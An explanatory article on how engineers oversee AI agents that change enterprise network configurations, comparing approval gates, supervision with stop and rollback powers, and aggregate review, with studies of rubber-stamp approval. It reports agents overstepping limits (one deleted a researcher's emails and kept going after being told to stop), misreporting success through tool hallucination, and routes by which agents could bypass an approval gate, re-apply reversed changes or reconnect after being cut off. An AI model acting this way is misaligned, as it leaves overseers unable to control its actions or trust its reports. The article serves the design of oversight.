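# Human-in-the-loop, human-over-the-loop and human-above-the-loop oversight of AI agents in enterprise networks

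## Network agents and the three positions of the human

An enterprise network consists of the switches, wireless access points, routers and firewalls that an organisation runs in its offices, branches and data centres, and the links between them. Engineers have long configured these devices by hand or with scripts. Network vendors now also sell AI agents, which use a language model to plan a series of steps and carry them out through tools that read the state of network devices and change their configuration. An organisation that uses such an agent has to decide how its engineers will oversee it. They can approve each change before it happens (human-in-the-loop), watch the agent work and stop it or reverse its changes (human-over-the-loop), or set its goals, permissions and limits in advance and review the results in aggregate (human-above-the-loop).

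### One office floor

A typical office floor has a few Wi-Fi access points in the ceiling. A cable connects each one to a switch in a cupboard, and another link, the uplink, connects that switch to the rest of the building. In a campus design manual from Juniper, a network vendor now owned by HPE, the link between access point and switch is a trunk, a single link that carries several separate segments of the network, called VLANs (virtual local area networks). The uplink is usually a trunk too. Staff laptops may be in one VLAN, desk phones in another and door readers in a third, and traffic passes between them only through a router or firewall.

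Switches tell the segments apart by the VLAN number in each packet's tag, and every trunk port has a list of the VLANs it may carry. On the switches covered by one Cisco guide, the list includes every VLAN from 1 to 4094 until an engineer narrows it. According to the command reference of another vendor, Extreme Networks, the switch discards any packet tagged with a VLAN to which the receiving port does not belong.

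Now suppose the staff VLAN, number 30, is missing from the allowed list on the third floor's uplink. A laptop joins the Wi-Fi with full signal and broadcasts a request for a network address. The DHCP server, which hands out addresses, is beyond the uplink, so the request reaches the switch in the cupboard and goes no further. Nobody on the floor can work. The repair is one line on the switch: `switchport trunk allowed vlan add 30`.

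Most configuration changes add, remove or replace a few of the lines of text that hold a device's settings. On many devices a line takes effect as soon as the engineer presses Enter. This is dangerous because the command that adds VLAN 30 is also valid without the word "add". With "add", according to the Extreme Networks reference, the command extends the current list "instead of replacing the list". Without it, VLAN 30 comes up, but the phones, the door readers and possibly the segment through which engineers reach the switch all go down. On the link that joins a building to the rest of the network, the same mistake cuts off the building. On a trunk into the data centre, it can take away services that the whole company uses.

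Engineers know this mistake well. On a forum for IT professionals, a user posting as thomas_ warned that after leaving out "add", "you may suddenly find that your SSH session is no longer responding". SSH is the remote connection through which the engineer was typing. Another user in that discussion had changed the company's access-control server after too many outages, so that nobody could run the command without "add". De'Ath (2012) told Cisco's user forum that adding VLANs to a trunk had removed the old ones and caused "a major outage". He was sure that he had typed "add", and was told that in that case it should not have happened. These posts don't show how often the mistake occurs, but they do show that experienced people make it and that it can cut the connection needed to undo it.

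### The control loop, with a script and with an agent

Every repair of this kind follows a cycle of observing the network, diagnosing the fault, deciding on a change, making it and checking the result. This cycle is the control loop, the "loop" in all three terms. Red Hat, an enterprise software company, describes an AI agent's loop in nearly the same steps (perceive, decide, act, take feedback).

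Juniper's *Wired Actions*, part of the documentation for its Marvis assistant, describes a fault similar to the office-floor one, in which an access point uses a VLAN that is missing from its switch port. Marvis compares the VLANs in the traffic of the access point and its clients with those on the switch port to identify which device lacks the setting. If the customer has turned on automatic tests, these probe the suspected path. The software can then add the VLAN, after which the cloud platform monitors the switch for a while to confirm that the fault is gone. For the office-floor fault itself, Marvis compares the allowed VLANs at both ends of the link between two switches. In that case the documentation recommends verifying the interface configuration, which leaves the repair to a person.

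Much of the difficulty is in the diagnosis. When Juniper's Mist team searched for missing VLANs by looking for those that carried no traffic over a 24-hour window, it flagged more than 33,000 access points. Most of these alarms were false because some VLANs are silent on purpose. A quarantine segment may be waiting for a suspect device, and a company may configure a segment at every site for old equipment that only a few sites have. A machine-learning model that sorted VLANs by their traffic patterns cut the list to 607 missing VLANs, and Juniper says that customers confirmed every one. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it gives no count of the missing VLANs that the model overlooked.

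None of this needs a language model. Juniper announced missing-VLAN detection in *October 11th 2019 updates* (2019), years before anyone sold language-model agents for networks, and a short script can do the repair by adding a specified VLAN to a specified port when certain conditions hold. An engineer can read such a script once and know every kind of change it will make, but the script can't handle anything its author did not foresee.

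A language-model agent can start from a complaint in plain words, such as "nobody on the third floor can get online". It chooses which logs to read, compares the third floor with neighbouring floors, and drafts a command, without following a preset order. Cisco's *Optimizing NOC Operations Through an Agentic Approach*, a white paper on network operations centres, contrasts agents that adapt to changing environments with automation that "relies on rigid rules for repetitive tasks". Cisco sells agents, but the contrast is fair.

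It also has a drawback, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes for agents in general. Because nobody specifies the steps, nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions and failures, so tests before deployment cannot cover them all. The paper also describes "tool hallucination", in which a model invents a tool, calls a real one with the wrong parameters or misrepresents what the tool returned. On the office floor, the agent could run the right command on the wrong uplink, or leave out "add", and then report success. An engineer who has seen an agent repair forty floors has good evidence about similar floors, but less than the engineer who read the script has.

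It is not always easy to tell which kind of automation a product uses. HPE (2026) announced "autonomous actions" for its networks, including repairing missing VLANs, and credited them to agents and "agentic AI" without separating what a language model decides from what older detection software decides. Whether the steps are fixed matters a good deal for oversight.

### Two questions that fix the position

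Suppose the agent has found the gap on the third floor and drafted the line that adds VLAN 30. Must a person act before the change takes effect? Does a person see each change, or only the results of many?

| Position | Must a person act first? | What the person sees | On the office floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Yes | The single change, before it happens | The uplink stays as it is until an engineer approves the line |
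| Over the loop | No | The single change, as it happens or soon after | The agent adds VLAN 30; an engineer watching can halt it or restore the old list |
| Above the loop | No | Results in aggregate | Engineers have already allowed the agent to add VLANs on floor uplinks, and each month they read how many repairs held |

The human's position applies to a kind of action rather than to a whole product or company. A network team may let an agent read any device freely and repair floor uplinks under supervision, but require human approval for every firewall rule. The position for a given action can also change. HPE describes its autonomous repair of missing VLANs as an evolution from a "driver-assisted" version of the same fix.

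Real arrangements do not always fit the table neatly. An engineer who approves two hundred overnight changes from a one-line summary is formally in the loop, because the changes wait for approval, but the engineer sees no individual change and the approval may be little more than a rubber stamp. Another engineer might review yesterday's changes one by one every morning. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, studied roughly similar work, in which eight university tutors reviewed logs of students' conversations with an AI learning assistant. The tutors looked at individual conversations, but only after the students had received their answers. In a network, a morning review counts as over the loop as long as reversing a change still repairs the damage. If the third floor has already lost a working day, the review can only improve the next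 repair, which puts it closer to above the loop.

### Where the words come from

The idea of grading human control is older than the loop terms. In a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation, from a person doing the whole task to a computer doing all of it. The scale measures how much authority the machine has, but it has no separate names for different human roles.

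Mitchell and colleagues trace three origins of the term "in the loop". In aviation, the person is there to prevent harm; in autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, to give responses that train the model. When an AI agent asks for approval, the person may be filling all three roles at once, which helps explain why people who agree that there should be a human in the loop can mean different things by it.

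"On the loop" became common in the military debate about autonomous weapons, and its meaning varies even there. The British defence training card *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?* describes it as monitoring a system with the ability to intervene. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) gives the person on the loop control "only over autonomy planning" and lets only the person in the loop start or stop the automation. By that definition, an engineer who can halt the agent halfway through a change is in the loop.

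The European Commission's expert group on AI added a third term to these two, "human-in-command", in its 2019 ethics guidelines. It describes a human who oversees a system's overall activity and decides when and how to use it. This is close to "above the loop" but broader, since it includes the decision not to use the system in a given situation. Red Hat, however, uses the same phrase for direct control over a subordinate tool, as in robotic surgery.

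"Over" has the least settled meaning of these terms. Here it means the same as the more common "on". Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) also equates the two, writing of "human-over-the-loop (or human-on-the-loop)". Its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* uses the term for a monitoring role in which the person can take over when the system encounters something unexpected. The British training card distinguishes "over" from "on". In its usage, a person "over" the loop has strategic oversight but lacks granular control, and may have less information on which to base an intervention. That is much closer to what "above" means here. Red Hat includes both "above" and "over" in a list of ten positions, and the only difference between them is that "over" has an explicit veto.

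No standard applies the three terms to networks, and vendors often use them more loosely than the table defines them. Juniper's *Accelerating the journey to self-driving networks with new agentic AI-native capabilities* uses "human-in-the-loop" to describe trust models for automated remediation. TechFinitive's *Meet HPE Juniper Networking’s new Mist AI agents* reports on agents that fix problems automatically while the IT team stays in control and is always the "human in the loop". If these agents act without waiting for the team, the team is over the loop. Other sources don't define oversight by the loop. Extreme Networks' *Beyond Human in the Loop* prefers "bounded autonomy", and an individual draft submitted to the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, uses "Intervention and Control" for the means to observe, constrain, correct and terminate agents. The TM Forum, a telecoms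 industry association, has numbered levels of network autonomy. A buyer who hears "human in the loop" from a vendor still has to ask what the agent does if nobody approves its action.

### A gate or a switch

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that this question marks a difference in kind. They start from a later version of the Sheridan scale, published in 2000. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object before going ahead. Baum and Laux say that this step changes the human's causal role from a gate that the action must pass through to a switch that can stop it, whereas the scale presents the step as one more increment of machine authority.

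Their definitions depend on what happens without the person. Someone is in the loop of a process if it cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. Someone is on the loop (over it, in the terms used here) if the process produces its decision by default and they can prevent, modify or override it. Suppose the agent on the third floor drafts its line at six in the evening, after the engineer has gone home. If the line needs the engineer's approval, VLAN 30 is still missing in the morning. If the line applies unless the engineer intervenes, the agent has changed the uplink, rightly or wrongly. An absent approver therefore leaves an existing fault in place, while an absent supervisor can let a new one through. A ticket with the note "will apply in ten minutes unless rejected" may look like a request for approval, but it puts the engineer over the loop because the change goes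 ahead by default.

Baum and Laux conclude that a required approver is part of the process, because the process cannot run without the approver's step, whereas a supervisor stands outside the process and corrects it. They therefore assign human oversight, as the EU's AI Act uses the term, to the supervisor, and argue that a well-prepared supervisor can protect better than a perfunctory approver. One person may do both jobs, but this creates a conflict because engineers who help run a process are less detached when they judge it.

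As Baum and Laux themselves point out, the scheme's weakness is that the human's position depends on where one draws the boundaries of the process. The British training card gives the example of an air-to-air missile. The pilot decides to launch, and the missile then finds its own way to the target, so whether a human is in the loop depends on whether the loop includes the launch. Networks have the same ambiguity. If an engineer approves the task "restore service on the third floor" and the agent then makes six changes, the engineer is in the loop for the task but not for any of the changes. An approval therefore means little unless its scope is specified.

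Baum and Laux treat "above the loop" as two forms of correction from outside, not as a separate level at the top of this taxonomy. Periodic review adjusts future behaviour, and "anticipatory" control sets constraints and permissions before the system runs. Both act on the process as a whole, and neither can stop a given change. The second of the two questions concerns this difference, between an engineer who can deal with the line on the third-floor uplink and one who can only decide what sort of lines the agent may write. Baum and Laux require that people be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the constraints. A team that sets its limits once, with no way of returning to them, has made a design choice, and the system it then operates is close to what PDPC calls human-out-of-the-loop.

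## Human-in-the-loop: approval before each change

Many network operators want to start with human approval of each change. In RCR Wireless' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Tom Foottit of Cisco says that most of the company's customers want a recommendation they can validate first. He was speaking about telecoms operators, but the arrangement is the same in an office network. The agent diagnoses the fault and writes the change, and a person must approve it before it is executed.

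### The office-floor fix at the gate

The agent sends the gate a request for the third-floor uplink that lists the switch and port, the exact line (`switchport trunk allowed vlan add 30`), the reason for the change, its expected effect and the command to undo it.

*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) describes an approval gate that runs as a separate service, so that an organisation can apply the same approval rules to all its agents. The agent sends the service a request that includes the state of the task, the proposed action, the agent's confidence and any constraints that apply. The service uses written criteria to determine whether the action needs human review, looks up who holds the right role, and contacts that person by chat, email or another channel. The agent waits until the service returns a decision such as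 approve, reject or defer. The paper does not evaluate this design.

The engineer should see the change as a difference between two configurations, because a command on its own can hide its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 problem reports about agents that work on users' files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 of them partly to approval prompts that showed a command without its consequences. A prompt to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but the user who approves it authorises whatever the script contains. Network commands can mislead in the same way. Suppose the uplink currently allows VLANs 10, 20 and 40, for management traffic, desk phones and door readers:

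| Proposed command | Allowed now | Allowed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `switchport trunk allowed vlan add 30` | 10, 20, 40 | 10, 20, 30, 40 |
| `switchport trunk allowed vlan 30` | 10, 20, 40 | 30 |

A tired engineer can easily overlook the missing word in the second command. Three VLANs vanishing from the list are much harder to overlook.

The engineer also needs evidence that the fault is real and that this line would repair it. Useful evidence includes the allowed list at the other end of the link, the number of address requests from the third floor that got no reply, and the settings on the second and fourth floors. The engineer should also check whether a colleague removed VLAN 30 on purpose last night. The agent may have no way to find that out, which is one of the better reasons for asking a person.

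Before the gate accepts an engineer's answer, it has to check that the engineer has authority over that change. The engineer on duty may have authority over floor uplinks but not over the link that joins the building to the rest of the network. The request also needs a deadline, since its evidence gets older while it waits. If nobody answers by the deadline, the gate has to refuse the change, because approving it would take the engineer out of the loop. Refusal leaves the third floor offline, so the gate should try a second approver well before the deadline.

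Once the engineer approves, the gate's own software runs the line and reads the port's allowed list back from the switch. It then checks that laptops on the floor receive addresses and that the phones and door readers still respond. Cisco's *From Signal to Action* describes a similar last step in Cisco's own product, verifying "that the user experience has recovered". If the check fails, somebody has to undo the change, which also needs approval. It makes sense for the engineer to approve the rollback together with the original line. Otherwise the phones stay down while a second request waits for approval.

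### What makes the approval bind

An approval covers specific commands for a specific device. If the agent can still edit the commands afterwards, the device may receive something the engineer never approved. The approval gate should therefore store the approved commands and send them to the device directly, without letting the agent rewrite them. For the same reason, a proposal should contain the commands themselves, not a reference to a script that could change after approval.

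The network can also change while the proposed command stays the same. Suppose the agent had proposed the full list, `switchport trunk allowed vlan 10,20,30,40`, and an engineer opened the request at 9:00. At 9:10, a colleague adds VLAN 50 for security cameras. If the engineer approves the request at 9:20, the command removes VLAN 50, even though the diff on the engineer's screen showed no removal. The version with "add" would keep VLAN 50, but it would still change the wrong port if the colleague had moved the uplink's cable. As a safeguard, the gate should read the port again just before execution and send the request back if the current state differs from the one the engineer saw.

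An approval gate depends most on which credentials the agent holds. If the agent's own login can change the switch, the agent can bypass the gate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. In a network, the agent's account should be read-only, and the gate should hold the login that can write.

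The agent must not be able to reach this login or the gate's settings indirectly. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a deployment of coding agents for scientific work in which the agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. They have to ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a write could alter their own permissions. The nearest equivalent in a company network is probably the store of configuration files that a script applies to the switches every night. An agent that can edit those files can change the switches without approval, even if it can't log in to them.

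*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents are designed to look for another path after a denial. An agent refused permission to add VLAN 30 to the uplink could propose moving the staff Wi-Fi to VLAN 20, which the desk phones use. That proposal would reach the gate as a new request, and a different engineer, unaware of the first refusal, might approve it. The gate should show earlier refusals alongside the new request and let an engineer refuse a whole task as well as a single line.

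### The share that gets through

Suppose that a share p of the agent's proposals is harmful and that the reviewer catches a share d of those. The harmful changes that get through then make up p(1 − d) of all proposals. If p is 2%, 20 out of 1,000 proposals are harmful. Of these, 6 reach the network if the reviewer catches 70%, 16 if the reviewer catches 20%, and all 20 if the reviewer approves everything.

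The formula counts harmful changes but does not weigh them by severity. One of the six could be a missing "add" on the link that connects the building to the rest of the network, and the gate does not limit how far the damage spreads. d is also of little use without the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a d of 100% but also blocks every repair.

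The rates p and d are not independent, because as an agent improves, its reviewers see fewer errors and have less reason to expect one. If p falls from 2% to 1% while d falls from 70% to 40%, the share that gets through is still 0.6%, so the better agent would not have made the network safer.

### More proposals than reviewers

Cisco's *The Impact of Agentic AI on Network Operations* (2026), a preview of a survey with 1,396 respondents, reports about 4,100 IT alerts per organisation per day, roughly half of them related to the network. A practitioner closes about 21 a day, so closing 2,050 network alerts would take 98 people, which Cisco rounds to about 100 specialists. A typical network operations team has between 5 and 15 people, who could close 105 to 315 alerts a day, or 5% to 15% of the network alerts. According to Cisco, organisations close 46% of alerts without investigation. Cisco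 sells agents as the answer to this shortage, so it benefits if the shortage looks large.

A company can't work out from these figures how many approvers it needs. Someone who closes an alert by hand may have to find the cause and make the repair, while a reviewer judges a finished diagnosis and a drafted change. Also, not every alert leads to a proposal, because one failed link can set off dozens of alerts and many others are false alarms.

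The sum needs a review time, and two experiments suggest very different ones. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked people to judge whether an agent had answered a research question correctly, which took them about 230 seconds per answer. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve each action of a simulated assistant spent 142 seconds on 18 actions, or about 8 seconds each. Neither group reviewed network changes, but the two times make a plausible range. If an approver can spend six hours a day on reviews, the number of approvers comes out as follows:

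| Time per review | Approvers if every network alert leads to a proposal | Approvers if one alert in five does |
|---|---|---|
| 230 seconds | 22 | 4.4 |
| 60 seconds | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| 8 seconds | 0.8 | 0.2 |

At 230 seconds per proposal, even one proposal for every five alerts would fill nearly the whole working day of a five-person team. At 8 seconds, one person could handle every proposal with time to spare. A busy team can drift from the top row of the table to the bottom one without anyone deciding to, and the records would still show that a person had approved every change.

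Approvers also need spare time, because proposals do not arrive at even intervals. A quiet quarter of an hour in the morning is no help with a burst in the afternoon. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Take one approver who needs a time s for the average review, and let λ be the average rate at which proposals arrive. Reviews then take up a share ρ = λs of the approver's time. A new proposal finds, on average, L others at the gate, so its average wait is W = L × s. The number at the gate equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time that each proposal spends there, so L = λ(W + s). Substituting this for L gives W = ρ(W + s), and therefore

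W = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

With reviews of 230 seconds, the average wait is about 4 minutes when the approver is busy half the time, 15 minutes at 80%, 35 minutes at 90% and 73 minutes at 95%. Halving the approver's spare time, 1 − ρ, from 10% to 5% roughly doubles the wait. Several approvers with a shared queue would have shorter waits, though these also rise steeply near full load. The formula assumes that proposals arrive independently and that review times vary a lot. The independence assumption is optimistic for a real network, because one failed switch can produce many proposals within a minute, making the queue longest during an outage, when delays do the most harm.

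### How people approve agents' actions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. It is well known from older kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents make it worse. Approvers who see the agent's answer first tend to settle on it, and they gradually lose the skill to judge it when they no longer do the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", in which she observed that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. Their position paper has no experiment of its own, but several measurements from 2026 are relevant to its argument.

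When set to manual approval, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks the user for permission before it runs commands or modifies files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This rate alone doesn't show that users review carelessly, because if 2% of requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 98%.

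Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the tool in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. With p = 2%, reviewers who performed the same way would let through dangerous commands amounting to 1.7% and 1.9% of all proposals, so the gate would stop very few of them.

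Network engineers may well do better than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss because the stakes were just as low at the start of the session, although some testers may have just wanted to finish. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would normally include changes to a network that a company depends on.

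Yan found much higher catch rates. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excess actions and let through 94% of the necessary ones. Their decisions depended heavily on how helpful the action looked. They approved 88% of the assistant's unrequested calls to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% of its public posts saying that the user was travelling. Network reviewers may similarly approve an unrequested update to a switch's software because it looks helpful, even though the agent's task is only to add VLAN 30.

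The reason the two results differ so much is unclear. Yan's sessions were short, with each action described in plain language, while Anthropic's testers saw technical commands, often dozens of them. Either difference could explain much of the gap.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave reviewers far more time. They ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm, on an agent that performs tasks in a web browser. In the first study, one task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent had estimated a youth price that it could not find, and only three participants noticed. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

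For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old one, which they do not regard as a meaningful improvement. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident about it with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6). The published figures imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers they saw with the new display, so d was about 54% after nearly four minutes per review. The samples are small, but the result gives reason to doubt that a better display will solve the problem.

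People who use agents every day tend to stop approving each step. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching the agent and stepping in. It also estimates that a human is in the loop in some way for 73% of agent actions taken through its API, including 67% for complex tasks and 87% for the simplest ones. These estimates are rough because they rely on classifications by Anthropic's own model.

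All this makes approval records hard to interpret. Cheng and Cheng suggest that when people repeatedly approve similar actions, it may be safe to automate them. But *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A team that has approved 500 VLAN repairs in a row may have a very reliable agent or may have stopped reading the requests, and the approval count doesn't show which.

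### Remedies for rubber-stamping

None of these studies involved network engineers reviewing configuration changes, and their catch rates range from 5% to about 60%. They suggest that approval is likely, though not inevitably, going to become a formality when requests are frequent, technical and nearly always harmless, as they tend to be when every network change needs approval.

The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents, so people can say no to an agent. Some of those rejections were presumably about taste rather than danger. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that replace step-by-step requests with a single decision on an abstract plan. But a plan to "restore VLAN 30 on the third floor" looks the same whether or not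 the eventual command contains "add". Devin, a commercial coding agent covered in the same survey, has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code. A network gate could likewise require approval of the plan and then of the complete configuration difference, with no requests in between.

Another way to ask less often is to sort the proposals first. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends blocking forbidden actions, allowing low-risk ones automatically and sending only the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone. Sorting will let some harmful proposals run without review. If a share q of the harmful proposals reaches the reviewer and the rest run automatically, the share that gets through is p(1 − qd). Suppose p is 2% and d is 20% when the reviewer sees every proposal, so 1.6% get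 through. If sorting sends 90% of the harmful proposals to the reviewer and the lighter workload raises d to 60%, the share that gets through falls to 0.9%. If d rises only to 22%, the share stays at about 1.6%, so the company saves its engineers some time but is no safer.

Yan's experiment suggests that d may not rise at all. One group of participants set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They received 10.9 requests on average, compared with 18 for people who were asked about every action. Yet they blocked only 97 of 245 excess actions, or 40%, and had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then mostly said yes when the assistant asked. Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment, which weakens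 the comparison, but the result still counts against the idea that people become more careful just because they get fewer requests.

Another remedy is to give reviewers evidence that the agent did not write. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its automated reviewer sees the user's request and the proposed action, but not the agent's explanation, so that the explanation can't lead it to a bad decision. When the developers included the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the reviewer did worse on a test set of actions that exceeded what the user had authorized. Without them, it still missed 17% of the 52 real cases in that set.

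The reviewer in that test was a model, and how far the result applies to people is an open question, though the browser studies suggest that some of it does. One participant accepted an order because the agent's log listed three items, although the shopping basket in the browser held only two. The new display in the third study had the same weakness. It marked a requirement as complete whenever the agent's record did, even if the record was wrong. A network gate can fairly easily show reviewers evidence that doesn't come from the agent. The gate can read the allowed list from the switch and calculate the difference itself, and the monitoring system can supply the number of unanswered address requests. The agent's own explanation can go at the bottom of the page.

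Evidence is of little use to an approver who has no time to read it or no freedom to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues recommend separating the approver from anyone who benefits from the approval and dropping targets that reward speed. If an engineer's own ticket for the third floor is overdue, for example, someone else would review the repair. The researchers also recommend that approvers write down their own view before seeing the agent's, take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without assistance. These practices leave less time for reviews, so a company that wants four-minute reviews and short waits has to keep its approvers well below full load. Their managers may find that hard to defend when the queue looks empty. Time alone isn't enough, since many wrong answers got past people who had four minutes.

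A company can measure whether its chosen remedies work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the agent's proposals and counting how many the approvers catch. For example, the gate could occasionally present a command without "add" and block its execution whatever the engineer decides. If the approvers catch 21 of 30 planted errors, the estimate of d is 70%, plus or minus about 16 percentage points, which is imprecise but enough to distinguish a working gate from one with a catch rate of 20%. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that a manager could use the scores against individual engineers. Approvers may also learn to spot the planted errors without getting better at spotting real ones, so the planted errors have to resemble the mistakes the agent actually makes.

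## Human-over-the-loop: supervision with the power to stop and reverse

An approval gate makes every good repair wait for an engineer, and the experiments suggest that it still lets many bad ones through. Under supervision, the agent repairs the third-floor uplink at once, and an engineer steps in only if something looks wrong. Cowen and Williams call these "management by consent" and "management by exception". They prefer consent wherever there is time for it, because it keeps the operator engaged.

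### The office-floor fix without the gate

At 9:00 the agent finds that VLAN 30 is missing from the uplink. The software that holds the write login saves the port's current settings and adds the VLAN without waiting for approval. It then notifies the engineer on duty, showing the allowed VLANs before and after the change and the command that restores the old list. The notice should come from this software, because an agent that misreads the result of its own command would also misreport it.

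For the next few minutes, monitoring software or the engineer runs the same checks they would run after an approved change. If the phones stop working, the engineer stops the agent and restores the saved list.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide human oversight into monitoring and intervention. They argue that to intervene, a person needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. An engineer who reads the notice while on a train and cannot log in to the switch may have the understanding but lacks the control.

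### Veto, pause, reversal and revocation

The power to "stop the agent" can mean any of four things, and a product that offers one of them may lack the others.

| Power | What it does | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Blocks an announced change before a set delay runs out | The original fault, which lasts at least as long as the delay |
| Pause | Keeps the agent from taking further steps | Every change already in place, including half of an unfinished job |
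| Reversal | Restores an earlier configuration | A running agent that can make the same change again |
| Revocation | Removes the agent's access to the devices | Every change already in place |

Pausing an agent partway through a change can itself cause damage. Suppose the agent is moving the third floor's staff from VLAN 30 to VLAN 31 and has changed the access points' ports but not yet the uplink. If an engineer pauses it there, the floor stays offline until somebody finishes the move or reverses the port changes.

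If the engineer removes VLAN 30 from the uplink without first pausing the agent, the agent can detect that the VLAN is missing and add it again. It is safer to pause the agent, then reverse the change, and revoke the agent's access if it does not stay paused.

NETCONF, an IETF protocol that software uses to configure network devices, separates stopping from reversing. One of its commands ends another user's session. According to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, the published corrections to the standard, this command aborts whatever is in progress but in general "does not roll back configuration" that the session has already changed.

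An agent can also reconnect after its session is ended. The standard *NETCONF Protocol* (Enns, 2011) discusses a user who has locked a device's configuration. Ending the user's session releases the lock but leaves a race over who locks the configuration next. Removing the user from the central login server would help, but not on every network, for example where users log in with SSH key pairs. Revoking an agent's access therefore means finding every credential it holds, including any keys stored on individual switches.

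Agents have no common standard for any of this. *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks* (Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the IETF work on one. It separates control, which sets an agent's boundaries before it runs, from intervention, an emergency action once something has gone wrong. Today's interventions mostly use general-purpose tools, such as killing a process, cancelling an API key or blocking traffic. These largely either leave the agent running or stop it completely. Killing the process, for example, can't stop one kind of action while others continue, and it loses the record of what the agent had done and was about to do.

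Wu and colleagues want a range of interventions, including narrowing the agent's scope, suspending a task, rolling back and terminating. Some agent frameworks can already pause and resume a task, but only through their own code, so an outside supervisor has no standard way to send those commands. Their draft describes the problem but does not solve it, and it has no formal standing in the IETF. A companion draft, *Architecture and Requirements for Observability, Control and Intervention of Network Management Agents* (Wu and Contreras, 2026), lists requirements for the link between agents and the systems that supervise them. For now, a company that wants all four powers has to build or buy them separately for each agent.

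### A change that undoes itself

For reversal, at least, network engineers have had a good tool since long before language-model agents. NETCONF's confirmed commit is a change that the device itself undoes unless somebody confirms it in time. It works as follows:

1. The agent's software locks the device's draft configuration, called the candidate, and edits it. The running configuration stays as it was.
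2. The software commits the candidate with a "confirmed" flag, which despite its name means "still to be confirmed". The device applies the change and starts a timer, by default for 600 seconds.
3. If a second, ordinary commit arrives before the timer runs out, the change stays.
4. If none arrives, the device restores the configuration it had before.

The software can also cancel the change early or send another confirmed commit, which restarts the timer. If the session ends before the confirmation, the device restores the old configuration without waiting for the timer.

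Because the timer runs on the device, it works even if the device loses contact with the network. Suppose the agent leaves out "add" on the link that joins the building to the rest of the network, and the new list excludes the management VLAN. Nobody can reach the switch to repair it, but no confirmation can reach it either, so the switch restores the old list by itself within ten minutes.

Some correct changes also break the connection, for example when the agent moves the management VLAN on purpose. The software can attach a token to such a commit so that any later session presenting the token can confirm it. The IETF mailing-list discussion *RFC 6241 Ambiguity* describes surviving such a disconnection as the token's main benefit. With a token, ending the session no longer reverses the change, so an engineer who cuts off the agent has to cancel the change or wait for the timer to expire.

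The protection disappears if the agent confirms its own change after a poor check. Suppose the agent sets the uplink's VLAN list to 10 and 30, which drops the desk phones on VLAN 20 and the door readers on VLAN 40. The switch still answers on VLAN 10, and laptops on VLAN 30 still receive addresses. If the agent checks only those two things, it will confirm the change, and the timer will no longer restore the old configuration.

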